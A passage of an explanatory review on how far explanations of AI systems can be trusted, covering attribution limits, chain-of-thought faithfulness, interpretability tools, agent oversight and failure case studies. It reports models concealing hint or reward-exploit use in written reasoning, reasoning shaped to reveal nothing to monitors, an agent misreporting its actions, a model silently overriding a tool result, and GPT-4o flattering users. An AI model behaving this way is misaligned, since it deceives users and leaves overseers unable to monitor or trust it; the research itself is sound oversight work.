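Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more basic limit. If a model uses only one feature, debt, then the Shapley share of debt is the applicant's score minus the average score, or 540 − 620 = −80. In one such model, paying off 1,000 raises the applicant's score. In another, paying off 1,000 lowers it, but the scores of people with very different debts keep the average at 620. The share is −80 in both models, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether paying off debt would raise the score.

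The theorem covers techniques with two properties. Their shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and if a model only adds up separate curves, each feature's share depends on its own curve alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. There are also two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can take values on either side of the applicant's own, and the comparison group includes people some distance away.
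- The model is flexible enough to behave in one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually are, whereas linear models are not.

Under these conditions, no way of reading the shares is guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting the effect of changing a feature. A guarantee has to hold even for the worst possible model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary ones. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked how well explanation methods could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on data in tables, but not on images.

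*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to counterfactuals. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some way in which the model might treat other people. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, its SHAP values rule out nothing, and an ordinary counterfactual rules out nothing beyond the one case it describes. Collecting many explanations does not help. If the tree's depth is limited, both SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals become informative. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative even for complicated models. If an applicant is refused, for example, the model must also refuse everyone who is closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. The search software that companies use seldom offers that guarantee.

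This standard is strict because it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty, and real loan models are probably less erratic than the mathematics allows. But it strengthens Rudin's case for readable models, since Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation of a single decision can support wider conclusions only if the model is simple and the reader knows this.

The best response to both results is to ask a narrower question and test the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In their example, a tester wants to know whether a model responds to any of ten features, and knows that its output cannot change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 percent of the cases in which a 5 percent change in the inputs moves the output by over 1 percent, with no false alarms. A lender's computer could probably complete these runs in seconds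 or minutes. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method suits narrow questions, such as whether a particular applicant's age matters, rather than a full description of the model.

### Explanations supplied by the company under audit

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest provider, such as a lender, can build a model that discriminates while LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to harmless features. Both techniques test a model on artificial cases, and the results may reveal little about how it treats real people. Researchers call it fairwashing when an organisation uses explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

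A company may not need to tamper with anything, because it can try several techniques, baselines and training runs and hand over the most flattering result. Caraker and colleagues warn that SHAP is unreliable for detecting whether a model discriminates through a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for race, because the conclusion can change with each training run if the features are correlated. Günther and colleagues add that explanations are hard to audit after the fact.

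An auditor should therefore treat a supplied explanation as a claim to be tested. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against manipulated LIME and SHAP explanations, but there are simpler checks that rely less on either technique:

- Ask for the settings behind the explanation, including the comparison group, and try to reproduce it.
- Take real past applications, change one feature such as age, and compare the new scores with what the explanation implies.
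- Compare refusals and defaults across groups, which requires no explanation at all.

The auditor must at least be able to run the model for the second check and have records of outcomes for the third. If the lender supplies only finished explanations, the auditor can check whether they are consistent with one another, but not whether they are true.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. If the comparison group gets no help, the result combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the explanation.

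Early experiments were discouraging. In a series run by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify beer reviews and Amazon reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

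The newest meta-analysis devoted to explanations, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), also found a modest average benefit. It combined 27 articles, three times as many as the only earlier meta-analysis of this kind. People performed better with explained AI support than with no support (4,589 participants), but explanations added only a small gain over AI support without them (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature shares, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

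*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents an automated review of 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means that a typical person with AI outperformed about 70 percent of those without it. The gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. However, the explanations may not have caused the difference, because the gain was measured against people who had no AI and the experiments also differed in other ways.

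They also found that, in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. If a lender's model is more accurate than its loan officers, the officers' changes to the model's decisions may on average make those decisions worse, whether or not the officers see an explanation.

One likely reason is that an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge whether a prediction is correct. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on predictions that came with a language model's explanation. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. Their average accuracy did not improve, and persuasive explanations made them slower.

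### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations seem to help when they make a prediction easy to check. In five studies with 731 people, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants to solve mazes with an AI's suggestions. When the maze was hard and the explanation let people check the suggested route quickly, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. On easy mazes, the explanation made little difference, since people could check the route without it.

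*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) fits this account. People inspecting products and chest X-rays did better when the AI's predictions came with explanations than when they used a black-box AI. In the product task, participants inspected 200 images each and took about 4.5 seconds per image in both groups. An inspector who is shown where a suspected defect lies can look at it. A loan officer, however, can confirm that the late payments are on file but has no quick way to check whether they justify taking 30 points off the applicant's score.

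The review *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that over-reliance can fall when people must form their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think first. These reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants disliked the most effective ones. A lender could ask its officers to record a provisional decision before the score appears, though this would take time and some officers would probably enter anything to get past the screen.

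Feedback might also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. Such feedback is difficult to give in lending, because an officer may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaulted and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the best kind of support depends on the task, and recommends measuring both how confident people feel and whether they recover from the AI's errors. To find out whether its explanations work, a lender should run a trial with its own officers that includes some cases with scores known to be wrong.

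Developers probably benefit most, because they can correct a suspected fault and run the model again. A misleading explanation wastes some of their time, but they discover the error when they test the correction. Günther and colleagues accept this use, even though they consider the same explanations too weak for high-stakes decisions about individuals.

### Acting on a decision or contesting it

Both meta-analyses measure how well people perform a task, so neither shows whether refused applicants can use an explanation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, where the applicant accepts that the decision was correct and tries to qualify next time, from contestation, where the applicant believes the decision was wrong and wants it reversed.

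Counterfactuals are designed for recourse, and they give an applicant no evidence that the lender made a mistake. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to see the data the lender used, know what would count as an error, and reach someone with the power to change the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats explanations as only a basis for contesting a decision, because success also depends on conditions such as legal protection. If a loan officer made the final decision, the applicant would also need to know how the officer used the score, which an explanation of the model cannot show.

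## What can users inspect in a language model or an AI agent?

Feature shares and counterfactuals suit a model that turns a short list of inputs into one score. A language model produces hundreds or thousands of outputs in a row, and an agent also acts on them. Users of these systems instead have to look at the reasoning a model writes down, the sources behind its text, its internal activity, and the record of what an agent did.

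### Why feature shares say little about long texts and agents

Each token that a language model writes depends on its own earlier output as well as on the input. For an input *x* and an output of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

Each output token needs its own explanation. Suppose the lender's payslip agent reads 1,000 tokens and writes a 300-token note about an applicant's income. Assigning each input token a share of the credit for each output token produces 300,000 numbers, which leave out the influence of the note's own earlier words. If the first line of the note mistakes overtime for basic pay and the last line calls the income stable, the word "stable" probably depends more on the first line than on the payslip. Even accurate shares for that word would not lead the loan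 officer straight to the mistake.

SHAP is also hard to apply to agents. It needs a value for every combination of contributors, but *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that most combinations of an agent's components are meaningless. For example, an agent that cannot read documents has nothing to plan with, so nobody can calculate what planning alone contributed. An agent's errors may also surface late. In the paper's example, a misreading limits the agent's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool after four steps, and causes a failure only after seven.

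*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested SHAP and LIME on agents that handled airline customers' requests and did research on the web. These techniques could show which general kinds of behaviour were associated with success, but not what had gone wrong in a particular run. The team did better by having a language model read the record of each run and mark which rules the agent had broken. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Because a language model made the marks, somebody has to check those too.

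### Testing written reasoning with a planted hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like the ideal explanation, because anyone can read it. To find out whether it is faithful, researchers plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint such as a remark that an expert favours answer B.
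3. They keep only the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2 percent of the time.

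Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, and the share of hints they acknowledged ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rate also varied by type of hint and was 53.9 percent for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, which suggests that a user who sees only the answer misses most of them. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

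The test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, reasons made up to fit an answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two others. A model may need to write the text to calculate, even though the words do not describe the calculation. It may also encode information in its choice of words. Testers check for the first by changing or deleting parts of the reasoning and measuring whether the answers get worse. They check for the second by rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning, then measuring whether the answers get worse.

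*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. One sign is that a model defends the same answer to contradictory questions. A loan officer can test for this without special access by asking an assistant whether applicant A earns more than applicant B, and then whether B earns more than A. If it says yes both times, at least one of its two arguments is wrong, even if both sound sensible.

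### Is the reasoning of current models still informative?

Readers can learn less from the reasoning of some of the newest models than from that of their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which a second model used Astra's reasoning to answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. The score depends on how many real influences the second model detects and how many cases it correctly clears, so flagging every case would give a score of zero. Astra scored lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

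Most of the drop came from Astra writing less reasoning, often only a little and sometimes none. When its reasoning was longer, the gap mostly closed. The gap remained on some health questions where the testers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the opinion. However, Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did.

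Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about it 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described a desk, a mug and dust in the air, then gave the right answer. A reader of that reasoning would have learned nothing about how Astra reached the answer, although OpenAI found no evidence that it hides reasoning in code. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

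Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also considers its latest model harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning remains legible. None of the three leading companies publishes all five measurements that Davies and Bearman recommend.

Even honest and readable reasoning may not reveal which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut a model's reasoning off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They define a step's importance as:

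importance = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, without it)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second, about the position of one point, raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models asked to identify the important steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable.

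A model may keep writing out its reasoning after it has internally settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that this often happened in nine downloadable models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) warns that a correct answer does not show that the steps leading up to it are valid.

Written reasoning is still worth reading, because it can reveal mistakes. If the payslip agent's reasoning gives the monthly pay as 3,400 and the payslip has 2,400, the officer has found an error to correct. But finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Users also may not see the full text, since companies often show only a summary. Davies and Bearman accept that there are reasons for this, such as the risk that competitors could train their own models on the full text. They propose giving it to qualified outsiders, as developers did for METR,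 a non-profit that evaluates AI, in a pilot assessment.

### Citations and retrieval records

A model may cite a source that doesn't exist, that doesn't support the claim, or that the model didn't use. Users can check for the first two problems by looking up the source, but many probably don't. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

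A retrieval record lists the documents the software looked up and the passages it gave the model. It can reveal faults that a citation does not show. For example, if the lender's assistant cites "the lending policy", the record shows whether the model received this year's version or last year's. The record also includes passages that the model received but did not use.

To find out whether a passage influenced the answer, someone has to run the model without it. The tool ContextCite works much like LIME, but creates its variations by removing sentences from the supplied text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's own earlier reasoning, scoring how much each part influenced what came next.

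These scores share some of LIME's problems. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) criticises ContextCite for needing a lot of computation and being sensitive to redundancy. If a payslip and an employer's letter both state the applicant's income, removing either one may change nothing, because the model can still read the figure in the other. An officer could then wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

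### Tracing text back to the training data

A model may also repeat something from its training data, for which it has no document to cite. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds the longest stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data, which contains trillions of tokens. The tool then retrieves the documents that contain these stretches and ranks those documents by relevance. The search is fast because the tool uses a sorted index, in which each comparison rules out half of the remaining positions, so about 40 comparisons are enough to search a trillion tokens.

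A match proves that the same words were in the training data, but not that they are true or that this document caused the model to write them. The phrase may occur in thousands of other documents, or the model might have produced it anyway. To show that one document was the cause, researchers would have to compare the model with one trained without that document, which is far too expensive to do for each sentence.

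The absence of a match proves even less, since a model can paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each renamed variable interrupted the match.

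OLMoTrace is possible because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models. Most large AI companies disclose little about their training data, so outsiders cannot build a similar tool for the models that most people use.

### Looking inside the model

While a language model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary:

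activation ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each direction *d* may correspond to a recognisable concept, and nearly all the weights *a* are zero. An attribution graph then estimates how these features affected one another and the output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that such tools have taught researchers a great deal, but that their results are complex and have to be interpreted.

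*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer Anthropic tool that turns an activation into sentences. The tool consists of two copies of a model trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

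They tried it on a model completing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 finished the second with "rabbit". The tool's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the line. To check this, the researchers intervened:

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
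2. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and calculated the difference between the two.
3. They added a scaled version of that difference to the model's activation at the line break and let it finish the poem.

"Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, so the description captured part of the plan at best.

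Another experiment provides good evidence that editing a model's activations can do more than make an added word, such as "mouse", more likely to appear. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its standing instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, although the edit did not insert any number into the text.

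The tool's sentences still need checking because it often makes false statements about the text, and further training did not make them less frequent. Given a passage on Korean history, for instance, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens. These findings cover only statements about the text, because nobody has a correct account of what a model is computing to check other statements against.

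The descriptions account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations from a single layer of the model. This is not the share of the model's behaviour that the tool can explain. A description could capture most of an activation and still leave out the detail that determined the answer.

Few users can apply these tools to the models they rely on, because the tools require access to a model's weights or at least its activations. Anthropic can examine Claude, and it has released its code along with trained versions of the tool for popular open models. A lender that runs an open model on its own computers could use them, but one that rents a model over the internet has to trust the provider's findings.

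### What an agent's action record shows

The record of an agent's actions is easier to use. In another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool the testers had rigged. The correct answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph suggested that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the tool's result. But anyone who compared the tool's output with the reply could have noticed the discrepancy without seeing inside the model.

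Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for AI agents, shows the user the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and regular screenshots. The user can edit the plan and take over the browser, and must approve irreversible actions.

An agent's description of what it did can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed a participant who believed an agent's report that it had added three items to an online shopping cart, when the cart contained two. An agent's plan is no more reliable, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that experienced programmers sometimes treat plans as an accurate guide to what an agent will do.

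### Do people who supervise agents notice errors?

Companies depend heavily on people to catch agents' mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 systems in use. It found that 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation and 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Users often miss an agent's mistakes. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, 12 employees of a technology company asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

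The team then tried three ways of summarising a finished task, again with 12 people:

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the participants' comments help explain the result. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows those steps, while a list of assumptions draws attention to what the agent guessed. In a third study, an interface based on that list helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

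Programmers had similar trouble in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the available checks. The participants fixed 28 percent of these hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Experienced programmers did better than beginners, but frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

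Participants readily recognised faulty code when a check failed, but seeing a failure seems to have made them more vigilant only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but a lender that plants occasional errors to keep its officers alert should not expect the effect to last.

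A good display may not be enough for a user to supervise an agent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026), based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, found that supervisors need to know what a system can do, observe its actions, control it, and intervene in time, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council. An action record mainly helps with observation. Knowing what a system can do is already difficult for ordinary users. When 31 people tried two commercial agents for *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), they completed most of the simple tasks, but the agents' abilities did not match the participants' expectations.

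### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it shows | Who can use it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Text the model produced before its answer | Users, often only in summary; some approved outsiders in full | Useful for finding mistakes, but weak evidence that there are none |
| Citations and retrieval records | Which documents the model named or received | Anyone who can open them | Good for checking a claim; influence on the answer needs a separate test |
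| Training-data matches | Which phrases occur in the training data | Users of models with public training data | Reliable for exact wording, but not for truth or cause |
| Features, graphs and descriptions of activations | Concepts that may have influenced the output | People with access to the model's internals | Good for forming hypotheses, which need testing by intervention |
| Action record | Which tools the agent used and what came back | Users in part; deployers and auditors in full | Strong if separate software records the events, weaker if the agent describes them |

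A loan officer who doubts the payslip agent's note should start with the tool results and the payslip, because neither depends on the agent's account of its own work. The agent's written reasoning may then help locate the mistake. Examining the model's internals makes sense only if the same mistake keeps happening and the provider's engineers need to find out why.

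## In which parts of a system do failures begin?

Researchers and companies have traced failures to every major part of an algorithmic system, from the choice of target variable to the people who act on the output. In several of the best-documented cases, the problem began outside the trained model. The cases show what kind of evidence exposed each fault, but not how common each kind of fault is.

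### Target variable: cost in place of need

US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. One widely used product scored patients by the predicted cost of their care, as a stand-in for need. Sick people usually receive more care, and insurers already have the cost figures. But two people with the same illnesses can cost different amounts if one finds it harder to see a doctor.

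*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. At a given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them, and the software treated the lower spending as a sign of better health. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

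The model was good at predicting costs, the task its developers had set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it did this equally well for Black and white patients. An auditor who checked only accuracy would therefore have found no racial gap. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise concludes that the model would have passed conventional validation. The researchers found the fault because they had a second measure of how ill the patients were.

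A lender could make the same mistake. Suppose its younger borrowers tend to default in their second year and its older borrowers in their first. A model that predicts default within a year would make younger borrowers look safer than they are, and it could still pass every accuracy test. An auditor would need payment records from after the twelfth month to find the fault.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Their study is therefore better evidence of how a poor target causes harm than of how much harm software causes at other hospitals.

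### Data and evaluation: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 (guessing gives 0.5), substantially worse than the figure Epic had reported.

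Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects to its defining sepsis by billing codes alone. Hospitals assign these codes to get paid, so they are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. The fault therefore lay partly in the labels, which Epic used both to build the model and to evaluate it.

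Another likely cause was the model's use of antibiotics as a feature. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a model can do well in a test partly by repeating what the doctors know. A warning based on those orders is accurate but comes too late to be of much use.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. That may be true, but it does not answer the main criticism, which concerns the model's AUC. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds, so changing the threshold cannot improve it.

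A model's performance at one hospital is also a poor guide to its performance at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the sepsis model's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. For the second row of the table, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

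| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The improvement is consistent with the diagnosis that the first version had poor labels and features, but it doesn't prove that diagnosis, because Epic also switched to a more flexible kind of model and started training it locally. These results don't show how much each change contributed.

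The second version also has faults. The University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of cases, while Emory Healthcare needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients, even if the model itself were sound. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within the next 12 hours. Despite the improvement, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

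### Training signal: a flattering ChatGPT

Engineers train a language model partly with reward signals, which are ratings of its responses. Training makes highly rated responses more likely, so choosing the signals is much like choosing the target variable in a loan model.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

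A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals each score the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Each new signal gets a weight of 20 percent when added, and the main signal gets the rest.

| Signals in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
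| Main signal and one new signal | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main signal and both new signals | 0.68 | 0.72 |

An engineer who tested either new signal separately would see the candid answer win. With both in place, training would favour flattery.

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the positive results. The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard against sycophancy because people who enjoy flattery will rate it well both in the training data and in the trial. The trial could therefore easily repeat the bias it needed to detect.

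OpenAI monitored how people used the new version of ChatGPT, noticed within days that it flattered them, and restored the old version. OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. Outsiders could see the flattery in ChatGPT's replies, but they could not check the cause without access to the reward signals and training runs.

### Instructions: Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is the standing text that a company puts in front of every conversation with a language model. The company can edit it in seconds without retraining the model, so changes can easily go out with little testing.

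Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on X. On 14 May 2025 it began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, was that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 that morning to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). After the May incident, the company began publishing Grok's system prompts.

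In July Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had brought back old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of them, including one describing Grok as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". xAI said the update also made Grok draw on users' existing posts, even when those posts contained extremist views.

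Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had also edited its published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The deliberate edit and the accidental one could both have contributed. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the same model on the same posts with each set of instructions, and xAI was in the best position to do that.

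Publishing the prompt allowed a journalist to find the edit. But other code may add text to a published prompt before the model receives it, so an auditor needs the complete text from the log.

### Serving software: three faults at Anthropic

Serving software sends each user's request to a server, runs the trained model's calculations and selects the tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

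| Fault | First appeared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors |
| Compiler bug | Late August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token |

The routing error initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

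A small error rate can affect many people because each person makes many requests. If 0.8 percent of requests fail at random, someone who makes 45 has about a 30 percent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The actual failures were not independent, because once a request had reached the wrong server, later ones in the same conversation tended to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than others.

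Anthropic found the faults through users' complaints after its own evaluations had missed them. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which helped hide the damage in the test results. The complaints were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the errors harder to reproduce.

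None of the three faults was in the trained model, so an auditor could have confirmed that the model's file matched its hash even while users were receiving Thai characters in the middle of English sentences.

### Human use: bail decisions in Kentucky

Officials can respond differently to the same output. Judges in Kentucky decide whether a defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. From March 2011 the state scored defendants from 0 to 24 on 12 questions, such as whether they had missed a court date before. Judges saw whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but not the exact score (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk (a score below 14).

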